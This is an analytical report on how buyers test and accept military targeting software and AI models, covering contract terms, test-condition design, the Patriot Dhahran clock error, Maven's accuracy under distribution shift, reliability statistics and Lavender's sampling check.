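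The ministry spent years on Fix to Field, a project to certify the helicopters. In 2007 it decided instead to convert them to roughly the standard of the existing fleet, which meant replacing the cockpit. The minister for defence equipment, Baroness Taylor, argued in the Ministry of Defence's *MoD responds to NAO report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2008) that this would get more Chinooks to Afghanistan in the shortest time. FlightGlobal reported that the auditors thought the ministry had been wrong to abandon Fix to Field, which would have cost £85 million more but was technically mature. The converted helicopters were due to be delivered from mid-2009 through 2010, at least seven years after they had first arrived.

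Caution also had a downside, because the armed forces were already short of helicopters. An official who refuses an opaque system should consider what troops lose without it as well as the errors they avoid.

### From flight software to targeting software

An engine controller has a fairly clear definition of correct behaviour, and a pilot will usually notice if an engine stops. But a targeting program's false detection can look exactly like a true one. Testers therefore have even more reason to look inside targeting software, though they will learn less from the source code if the important logic is in the model's weights.

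A buyer of a targeting model could be just as tempted as the ministry to argue from similarity. A supplier might point out that another army already uses its detector successfully. But if the new buyer has a different camera or flies over a different landscape, that record, like the Dutch cockpit, is evidence about a different system or different conditions.

An authority could also accept a target-recognition program on condition that a second source confirms every target. Like the Mk 2's weight limit, this would reduce the harm from an error without anyone having to explain the error. The two sources must be independent, because their agreement adds little if both rely on the same mistaken intelligence report.

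Britain has also had to accept a weapon without full technical information. It bought the AMRAAM air-to-air missile through the US government and had no direct contract with its manufacturer, Raytheon. The National Audit Office found that the Ministry of Defence had relied on American acceptance procedures and a small number of its own firings. Because the United States was withholding information, the Royal Navy began a programme of further firings to learn how the missile's fuze worked and how it coped with chaff, the metal strips that aircraft release to confuse radar. Test firings can replace some of the missing information, but each one uses up a missile and covers only one set of conditions.

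Germany's Euro Hawk was a more expensive failure. The surveillance drone combined an American Global Hawk aircraft from Northrop Grumman with German sensors from the aerospace group EADS. In May 2013, after spending more than €500 million, the defence ministry abandoned its plan to buy a fleet. It said certifying the drone for European airspace could cost up to €600 million more, with no assurance of success, and complained of missing technical documentation. The companies said reports of flight-control problems and excessive certification costs were inaccurate. Better access might not have saved the project, because the drone also lacked an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft, but it would probably have exposed the problem sooner, when Germany had spent less.

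### What to settle before signature

A buyer of targeting software needs at least these terms in the contract:

- The supplier will deliver the source code, weights, training data and records of how it trained the model, in a form that testers can run and by a date before the acceptance test.
- Testers may analyse this material by a named method, and may bring in an independent firm to do it. The supplier will build the software so that the method works.
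- The buyer's own trials count towards acceptance, and the buyer may refuse the system or withhold payment if it fails them.
- Subcontractors and data vendors accept the same terms.
- The supplier will not change the model without notice, and will keep the previous version available.
- The supplier may not train on the buyer's test data or operational records without permission.

The first of these covers much the same material that American testers should seek under the Department of Defense manual, but a supplier has no duty to provide it unless the contract requires it. The Mk 2 and Mk 3 both show why the second is needed, since having the code, or a late offer of access to it, was not enough when nobody had designed it for the checks the testers wanted.

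The British army's Challenger 2 tank shows why the third is necessary. The tanks passed the production test in the contract, which the manufacturer carried out, but then did much worse than the contract required in the ministry's own reliability trial. The ministry concluded that it could not reject them for poor reliability because they had passed the contract's test. This was an extreme case of a common weakness. In a third of the purchases that the National Audit Office examined, the contract's acceptance criteria did not fully reflect what the armed forces had asked for. One of these purchases was a naval radar that supplies target information to missile systems. It met its specification but fell short of the requirement in tracking objects and in availability, and the ministry expected to spend £45.1 million fixing this.

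Such terms are hard to add later. Once the supplier has the order, the buyer has lost most of its bargaining power, and the supplier can name a price for anything extra. The supplier may not have the right to hand over a subcontractor's code or a data vendor's images. Some material may no longer exist, for instance if nobody recorded which images trained which version of the model. Troops may also already depend on the system, and the auditors warned that taking equipment into service before acceptance is complete can weaken the ministry's negotiating position.

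### The Army's "black box"

The US Army discovered gaps in its access to Next Generation Command and Control while the new command network was still a prototype. The network is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril led the team building it, which included Palantir and Microsoft. An internal Army memo dated 5 September 2025, which Reuters reported on that October, called the prototype a "black box" and advised treating it as very high risk. The memo warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

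The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and dealing with such weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are plausible, since prototypes are expected to have faults and September is the right time to find them if fielding comes later. They also suggest that a buyer can quickly correct a lack of access if it checks early, while the suppliers still want the main contract.

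The memo was about security, but the same gaps would hinder any inquiry into a mistaken strike. Without a record of what users saw and did, investigators could not tell whether the software had given a wrong recommendation or an operator had ignored a correct one.

### Language models on classified networks

Developers of the commercial language models now going onto the Pentagon's classified networks generally keep the weights closed and publish only broad descriptions of the training data. Testers can read a model's answers and may get scores for candidate words, but they usually can't inspect its internal computations. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI does not yet apply to generative models, so testers cannot cite it when they ask for more access.

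Testers do not necessarily have access to a model's weights just because it runs on a government network. The weights may be stored in a secure government facility while the supplier controls the software that opens them. An official should therefore ask what testers are allowed to do with the model, as well as where it is.

A high score is hard to interpret when the supplier hasn't disclosed the training data. If the questions in a public test were also in that data, the model may have memorised the answers. Testers can write new questions and keep them secret, but if they run the test through a service whose records the supplier can read, the supplier may use the questions in the next round of training. The limit on the supplier's use of test data is meant to prevent this.

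Updates pose a more immediate problem. A supplier that improves a model's general performance may make it worse at one military task, and the evidence from the original acceptance test then applies to a model no longer in use. Classified networks offer some protection because many aren't connected to the internet, so someone has to bring each new version across. The acceptance authority can check the new version at that point. But the January strategy's 30-day target leaves little time for a check, and a supplier may not want to maintain an old version for one customer.

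One partial solution requires very little disclosure. The supplier can give the tester a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's numerical weights. If an independent party can recompute the fingerprint on the fielded system, the tester can confirm that the weights are unchanged without seeing them. The check must also cover the hidden instructions and filters around the model, because a supplier can change the answers considerably by altering only these.

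A model with openly available weights would solve the version problem, because the armed forces could keep their own copy and decide when to replace it. But most developers of such models do not release the full training data, so testers would still be unsure what the model had learned from.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Suppliers have good reasons to resist giving testers access to a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has a product that works as well as the original, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Government testers often rely on contractors, some of whom may work for the supplier's competitors. Wider access also creates a military risk, because an enemy with a stolen copy could keep testing camouflage patterns on it to find one that defeats it.

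Secrecy can also hinder the supplier. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* notes that the Pentagon may lack access to a company's proprietary data, and that security rules may stop the Pentagon from sharing mission data that would help train the model. The developer then trains on images that differ from the real ones, and the tester cannot tell by how much.

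A supplier can give testers access without handing over a copy. The testers can work on the supplier's premises, or an independent laboratory with security clearance can examine the model and report its findings, much as EDS-SCICON did for the Chinook. Testing on the supplier's premises protects the weights best, but the supplier may be able to see which questions the testers ask. An independent laboratory avoids this if it controls its own computers. A third option is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the code and weights and releases them under agreed conditions. Escrow agreements often allow release only if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product, which is too late for an acceptance test, so the buyer would have to add testing to the conditions.

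The access a buyer demands should depend on the use. Outputs and a fixed version may be enough to test a program that drafts supply requests. If the program nominates targets, an authority has good reason to demand that independent testers be able to run the weights on computers the supplier cannot observe, and inspect the training data or at least search it for overlap with the test. If the supplier refuses, the authority can still approve narrower uses, as the ministry did with the lightly loaded Chinooks, or buy from someone else.

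## Choosing the conditions and the data for the test

A program that finds most launchers in clear desert images may find few in snow, so a test score means little without a description of the test conditions. The authority therefore has to define the operating conditions, the range of places, weather, targets, opponents, data and running times for which it will accept the system. Testers then need cases that cover that range.

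### From a mission to test cases

A mission such as "find mobile missile launchers from the air in northern Europe" does not specify the test conditions. To choose them, testers can list the factors that might change the image, the target or the machine itself. They can draw on maps, weather records and intelligence on how the opponent hides its launchers, and can ask units with similar equipment how long they leave it switched on. For the launcher mission, the list might have six factors with four values each.

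| Factor | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Sensor and angle | Colour camera from the side; colour camera from overhead; infrared camera from the side; satellite image |
| Terrain | Open fields; forest; town; bare sand |
| Weather | Clear; haze; rain; snow |
| Object | Intact launcher; damaged launcher; inflatable decoy; ordinary lorry |
| Concealment | None; camouflage net; branches; partly inside a building |
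| Time since start | 1 hour; 8 hours; 24 hours; 100 hours |

A test case combines one value from each row, for example an infrared view of an intact launcher under a net, in a snowy forest, after 24 hours of running. The decoys and lorries let testers count false alarms as well as misses. The Minab strike suggests that a program that works from stored coordinates would need another row for the age of the intelligence.

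Early trials tend to use easy conditions. In late 2020, in the first of the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises with satellite images and an algorithm, the software had to find an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was a sensible place to start, but it was weak evidence of how the software would perform against an enemy who hides. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage.

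### Dhahran, 1991: a running time nobody tested

The last row of the table applies to software, which does not tire but can accumulate errors as it runs. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect Dhahran's air base did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error that had grown over the more than 100 hours the battery had been running.

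After the Patriot's radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system discarded the signals that showed the missile.

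The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer, a 1970s design, could store only 24 bits of it. GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 tenths, so the total error was:

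3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO gives the speed of a Scud as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed the missile travels about 575 metres in 0.34 seconds. GAO's table lists a shift of 687 metres for the same interval, which implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
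|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The 20 per cent figure came from Israeli measurements, and the other percentages are scaled from it. Officials in the Patriot project office told the auditors that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The battery at Dhahran had passed that point about 80 hours before the Scud attack.

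The engineers who designed the Patriot expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours at one site before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in permanent positions and left them on. A four-hour test against a Scud-like target would have produced a shift of about 10 per cent, and the Patriot would probably have passed.

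Target speed mattered as well as running time. An aircraft at 1,500 miles per hour travels only 40 per cent as far as a Scud in the same time. If the gate was the same size for both, the Patriot could have run for about 50 hours before losing the aircraft, compared with 20 for the Scud. Both trials could therefore have succeeded if testers had tried a fast target on a freshly started system and a slow target on one that had run for a day.

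The Army's project office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. Nobody used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. Officials assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. On the 21st the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have prevented the error from building up.

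Better records might have exposed the problem sooner. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against portable recorders because they feared these could shut the system down. The Israelis used portable recorders, and the Army learned of the shift from their data. After the war the Army ran an endurance test to check for other faults that appear only with time.

### Covering the combinations

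The launcher program's six factors with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. If each live trial took an hour, testing every combination once would take 171 days around the clock. Testers can strike out impossible or absurd combinations, but thousands would remain.

Combinatorial coverage selects a much smaller set. It assumes that most failures depend on one condition, or on two or three that coincide, and seldom on all six. The Dhahran failure fits this assumption because it needed both a long running time and a fast target. A fault in an Air Force trial of AI planning software also fits. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the kind of plan the software produced, which assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. The weapon might have been a good choice on a clear day, and the cloud would not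 have mattered to a weapon guided in another way. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that people find such subtle errors harder to catch than absurd ones.

To cover every pair, testers need each value of each factor to appear at least once with each value of every other factor. There are 15 ways to choose two factors from six, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 240 pairs. Each test case sets all six factors and so covers 15 pairs, which means testers need at least 16 cases. Reaching that minimum would require covering each pair exactly once, which is impossible with six factors, so the practical number is about 20, or half of one per cent of the full set.

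Those 20 cases leave most combinations of three values, or triples, untested. There are 20 ways to choose three factors, each with 64 combinations of values, so the table contains 1,280 triples. Each test case contains 20 triples, so 20 cases can cover at most 400. Suppose the program fails only when a launcher is under a net, in snow and seen from overhead. More than two thirds of the triples are missing from the 20 cases, and this one could easily be among them. Covering every triple takes at least 64 cases, and for this table 64 are enough. That is a modest number if testers have stored images to choose from, but a large one if each case needs an aircraft, a launcher and the right weather. A reasonable compromise would be to cover triples with stored images and pairs in live trials.

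Even complete coverage applies only to the factors in the table. If the Patriot's testers had left out running time, they could have tried all 1,024 combinations of the other five factors on freshly started equipment and still missed the fault.

Learned models may also react to details that no tester would think to list. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that small changes in the input can cause large changes in a model's output, and that extreme errors are not unusual for inputs far from the centre of the training data. One image of a launcher in a snowy forest therefore cannot represent all such images. Testers need several different images for each case, and the number depends on the error rate they have to rule out.

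### Why a good score may not carry over

Developers usually get their test images by setting aside part of the collection they gathered for training. The guidebook tells them to check that the parts are statistically similar, which makes sense for finding out whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. But a model can also score well by relying on patterns that exist only in that collection, such as the sand under most of the launchers.

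The problem appears when the system receives data from a different source, a change known as distribution shift. The new data may differ in the background, the camera, the season, the enemy's equipment or the share of images that contain a target. The Department of Defense's testers call one form of this last mismatch "giraffing", after models that were trained on pictures in which giraffes were too common and so report giraffes where there are none.

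The way developers divide the data can affect whether a test reveals poor performance on new footage. Drone video consists of many nearly identical frames, so if a developer has footage from 20 flights and divides the frames at random, the test set will contain almost the same pictures as the training set. Reserving four whole flights for the test gives a more realistic score, and reserving all the flights over one region gives some idea of how the model will perform in a place that wasn't in its training data. Developers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into several parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. This makes better use of a small collection, but if every part shows the same desert, the results won't show how the model performs on other terrain.

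An Air Force experiment in 2021 showed how far performance can fall when the data change. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile that a sensor viewed obliquely. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data, said that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

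The reported confidence is the more serious problem for an accepting authority. A buyer might plan to manage errors by showing operators only detections with high confidence scores. In this experiment, that filter would apparently have let most of the wrong answers through. Testers therefore need to compare confidence scores with results separately in each set of conditions, because a score that works as a probability under some conditions may be meaningless under others.

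The experiment does not show what caused the drop, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. A useful follow-up would have changed them one at a time. The 25 per cent figure also comes from a single experimental program and is out of date, since image recognition has advanced since 2021. The military shortage of varied data is harder to overcome. As Defense One pointed out, makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are difficult to get.

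### Maven's recognition rates

Project Maven, whose models supply detections to the Maven Smart System, is the best documented case of distribution shift in military service. Its first models were trained mainly on drone video of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, gives an earlier success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan.

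In Ukraine the detection models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after the United States collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the models, but Manson stressed that this took time. An authority that accepts a detector for one region might therefore test how quickly the supplier can adapt it to another, particularly if commanders expect to use it in the first days of a war.

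The most widely quoted figures come from Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center instead describes the same figures as 60 per cent for identifying a tank in good weather and 30 per cent in snow.

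A buyer can draw different conclusions from the two descriptions. If 60 per cent is an overall average, the good-weather rate must be higher. If it is the good-weather rate, the overall average depends on how much snow is in the test set. The same model would average 57 per cent on a set of images with 10 per cent snow and 45 per cent on a set with 50 per cent snow. Any average over test cases depends on the mix of cases in this way. A set that covers every pair of conditions is good for finding failures, but its average is not a forecast of the error rate in the field, because rare and common conditions count equally. To forecast that rate, testers have to weight the results by how often each condition will occur.

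The comparison with analysts is also unclear. Air Force Times gives no bad-weather rate for the analysts, who would presumably do worse in snow too. Manson reports that the Maven team had long struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also considered the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than an analyst and pass on what it finds for checking. That objection is reasonable if somebody does check, but checking what the algorithm finds does not recover the targets it misses.

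Figures from Maven's early days vary just as much. The roughly 80 per cent accuracy that Trajectory Magazine reported came from trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that special operators in Somalia disconnected the software because they found it useless, and that even after it had become more helpful, more than half its detections were wrong. Both accounts could be correct, because the places differed and a program can have high accuracy but low precision if targets are rare.

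No newer recognition rates for Maven appear to be public. In February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, had integrated the programme. The report is classified, and DoD OIG (2026) lists no redacted version. Even its single recommendation is secret, according to the public record of the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026). In 2024, NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit image-recognition models. According to NGA (2024), accreditation examines how a programme develops and tests its models. That could improve the evidence, but a buyer would still need the results for the region in question.

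SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) calls computer vision mature, both for detecting changes across wide areas and for following vehicles, vessels and launchers, and argues that the remaining obstacle is adoption. Manson is less positive. She says that a model trained on a large collection of ship images can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with one camera. The two views may partly concern different tasks. Noticing a new building at a known base is much easier than identifying a half-hidden tank in snow, so a detector can be mature for some rows of a test table and not for others.

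### Synthetic images and simulators

Testers will never have real images for every case. They can fill some of the gaps with synthetic data, which may be altered photographs, blends of real examples or the output of a simulator. Synthetic images are especially useful for changing one factor at a time. A tester can take a picture of a launcher in a field, add snow and leave everything else the same. If the program then misses the launcher, the snow is the likely cause. The Air Force could not identify a likely cause from its experiment.

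Artificial snow may differ from real snow in ways that people do not notice but that affect the model's output. According to the Department of Defense, a model trained on synthetic data will work in real operations only if the data share the relevant relationships with the real world, and developers and operators usually do not know beforehand which relationships those are. The guidebook suggests several partial checks. Testers can run principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a dataset varies, separately on the real and synthetic images and compare the results. They can also check whether different features most influence the model on each kind of image.

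Perhaps the most direct check is to compare the program's scores on synthetic and real images, which requires at least some real winter images. If the launcher program finds 90 per cent of launchers in synthetic snow and 50 per cent in real snow, the synthetic images are too easy and testers should not count them as evidence about winter. It also helps if testers use a different image generator from the developer's, since a model that has learned the quirks of one generator will do well on other images from it.

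A simulator imitates the whole situation, including the sensor, the surroundings and the system's response. It can run thousands of cases, some of them too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a mass missile attack. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended simulating thousands of cases and then running live trials of the extreme ones to confirm that the real behaviour matches. The guidebook adds that the simulator should run the system's actual software, because a simplified copy may lack the fault that matters. A copy of the Patriot's program on a computer with longer registers might have kept accurate time for weeks. To run the actual software, the buyer must have the rights to it.

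Testers need to validate the simulator for the particular use they have in mind. They can run the same cases live and in simulation and compare the results. Suppose the two agree on 18 of the launcher program's 20 paired cases, and both disagreements involve snow. The testers then have some reason to trust the simulator in clear weather, haze and rain, but good reason not to rely on it for snow until they find the cause of the disagreements.

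Matching live results in a few cases does not validate a simulator for all conditions. Live trials usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest, and according to the guidebook, existing methods cannot validate a simulator where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Small errors in the timing of simulated sensor signals can also produce false results. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department had published no procedures for validating learned models or the data behind them, so each programme had to decide how closely simulated and live results should agree.

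Testers can still use an imperfect simulator to choose the conditions for live trials. If it predicts that the launcher program works in haze down to a visibility of three kilometres and fails at two, testers will learn more from a few flights in visibility between those distances than from another dozen on a clear day. The flights would also show whether performance declines gradually, which gives operators some warning, or drops suddenly.

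## How many trials are enough, and what a pass rate means

Suppose the launcher program passes all 20 of the test cases that cover every pair of conditions. A program that fails one case in ten would still pass all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. Testers who want to rule out such a program need more trials, and the number depends on the failure rate the authority can tolerate.

### The zero-failure rule

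If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers choose n so that this chance is no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. If the system fails once, testers need a longer test to reach 95 per cent confidence.

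| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that a system that has passed has a failure rate below 1 per cent. If suppliers submitted mostly bad systems, many of those that passed would be bad systems that had been lucky.

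The rule applies separately to each kind of error. Testers need 299 images that contain a launcher to show that the launcher program misses fewer than 1 per cent of launchers, and another 299 without one to show that it raises false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of empty images. If the authority wants the same assurance specifically for snowy conditions, all of these images have to show snow.

A strict test can also reject a good system. According to the Safety and Reliability Society's *Reliability Demonstration*, any sampling test carries a risk of a wrong decision for both the producer and the consumer, and planners must specify both risks. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the buyer's limit. A plan that requires 299 trials without a failure will still reject it about 26 per cent of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 trials reduces that risk to about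 8 per cent.

Testers have to choose between these plans before the first trial. If they run 299 trials and extend the test to 473 whenever they see one failure, a system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. They should write down in advance the confidence, the sample size, the failure probability and the number of failures allowed. These are the main quantities in ASTM's *E3291-21* (2022), a guide to reliability testing.

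### Missiles and rare events

A program can process 299 stored images in minutes, but few buyers could fire 299 missiles, which would cost $299 million at a notional $1 million each. A buyer who can afford ten firings, and sees all ten succeed, has ruled out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

Rare errors are just as hard to measure. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war. If each sortie had passed a Patriot battery once, and the battery had wrongly fired at one in 10,000, it would have fired at about four aircraft. To rule out that error rate, testers would have to fly friendly aircraft past a battery 29,956 times without it firing at one.

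In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied similar reasoning to systems such as flight controls. They took a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait about 114 years.

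Finding and repairing faults does not make extreme reliability practical to demonstrate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this extreme.

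Systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough. A program that searches stored images comes closer to this case than a missile does. But someone has to establish the right answer for each image, and an analyst may need hours to confirm that a blurred shape was a launcher.

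Even so, an authority could reasonably ask for 2,995 labelled images before it accepts a detector. Proving a failure rate of one in a billion is infeasible, but that does not justify a small test when the question is whether a program is wrong once in ten times or once in a thousand.

### Saving trials

A fixed test continues to the end even if the answer is clear early. In a sequential test, which the Safety and Reliability Society also describes, testers can accept, reject or continue as the results come in. Suppose a buyer wants to accept a system that fails 1 per cent of the time and refuse one that fails 5 per cent of the time, with no more than a 5 per cent risk of error in either case. A fixed test needs 181 trials, and the system passes if it fails no more than four. A standard sequential plan accepts the system after 72 trials with no failures, 112 with one or 152 with two, and rejects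 it if a third failure comes within the first 48. On average, the sequential plan would need about 110 trials for the better system and fewer for the worse one.

The order of the trials matters more in a sequential test. If testers fly all the clear-weather cases first, they may accept the system before testing it in snow. They should randomise the order or run a separate test for each important condition.

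Bayesian methods save trials by counting earlier evidence. Freeman and colleagues developed ways for the Pentagon's operational test office to combine results from contractors, developmental tests, live-fire tests, simulations and operational tests. For example, testers who start by treating every failure rate as equally likely need 298 failure-free trials to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the developer has already run 200 failure-free trials, the testers need only 98 more if they count those trials in full, or 198 more if they count each as half a trial.

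Testers decide how much weight to give the earlier trials by judging how closely those trials resemble service conditions. A few hours of successful Patriot trials would deserve almost no weight in deciding whether to run a battery for 100 hours. Since the supplier benefits from a high weight, testers should set it before they see the results.

Near-duplicate images have the opposite effect, because they make a test look larger than it is. The zero-failure rule assumes independent trials, but if a program recognises a launcher in one frame of a drone video, it will probably recognise it in the next. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as:

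effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number from each flight, and ρ measures how closely results from the same flight agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With 3,000 images from 20 flights and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent images is about 40. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 7 per cent, whereas 3,000 independent images with no failures would rule out rates above 0.1 per cent.

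If there are no failures, testers cannot estimate ρ from the results, because they cannot tell whether failures would cluster by flight. The cautious choice is to treat the 20 flights as 20 trials, which rules out only failure rates above 14 per cent.

### From error rates to wrong names

A program with a low error rate can still make many errors if it searches a whole population. Suppose it scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are real targets. With a recall of 90 per cent, it finds 27,000 of the targets and misses 3,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it wrongly flags 9,700 of the 970,000 people who are not targets.

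| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 960,300 | 963,300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The program's precision is 27,000 ÷ 36,700, or about 74 per cent, so more than a quarter of the people it flags are not targets. As with the launchers, precision falls when targets are rarer. With only 3,000 real targets, it would be 21 per cent.

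An authority can calculate the size of the test from the precision it requires. For 90 per cent precision with 30,000 real targets, the program may wrongly flag no more than 3,000 people, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.31 per cent. To demonstrate that rate, testers need to run the program on about 970 people known not to be targets and get no false alarms. The calculation depends on an estimate of the number of real targets, which the enemy will try to hide.

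Changing the threshold can quickly undo a good result. Suppose officers lower it to find more targets, raising recall to 95 per cent and the false-positive rate to 3 per cent. The program now flags 28,500 real targets and 29,100 other people. Of the 20,900 added names, only 1,500 belong to real targets.

### Lavender's sample

The Israeli army reportedly approved wide use of the Lavender program after staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and judged 90 per cent of them correct. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

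A few hundred cases are enough to estimate precision fairly well. If the staff checked 300 people and judged 270 selections correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval, calculated with a formula suited to proportions this high, runs from about 86 to 93 per cent.

The number of errors grows with the number of people flagged. In a list of 1,000 names, that interval implies between 70 and 140 wrong ones. Four of the officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, which would mean about 3,700 wrong names, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,200. A larger sample would have narrowed the range but not reduced the number of wrong names. Because 3,700 people are only about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, a very low false-positive rate can still mean thousands of errors.

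The interval allows for luck in drawing the sample but not for mistakes by the people who checked it. If only 240 of the 300 selections were correct and the staff recognised half of the 60 errors, they would still have reported 90 per cent correct. This could easily happen if they relied on the same phone records as the program.

The pass rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The reported figure concerns affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, they would have recorded some civilians as correct selections.

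The sample's result also applied only to the threshold in use that day. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. As in the example of the million people, the added names were probably wrong more often than the original ones. After each change, the army would have needed a new sample, drawn mainly from the people it had added.

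The check also did not cover the later steps of an attack. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the legal question of who may be a target from classifying a particular person and from identifying and locating that person. Errors accumulate across these steps. If 90 per cent of classifications were right and the army then located the right person 90 per cent of the time, only 81 per cent of attacks would be aimed at the intended kind of target in the right place. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given a phone to a relative or someone else.

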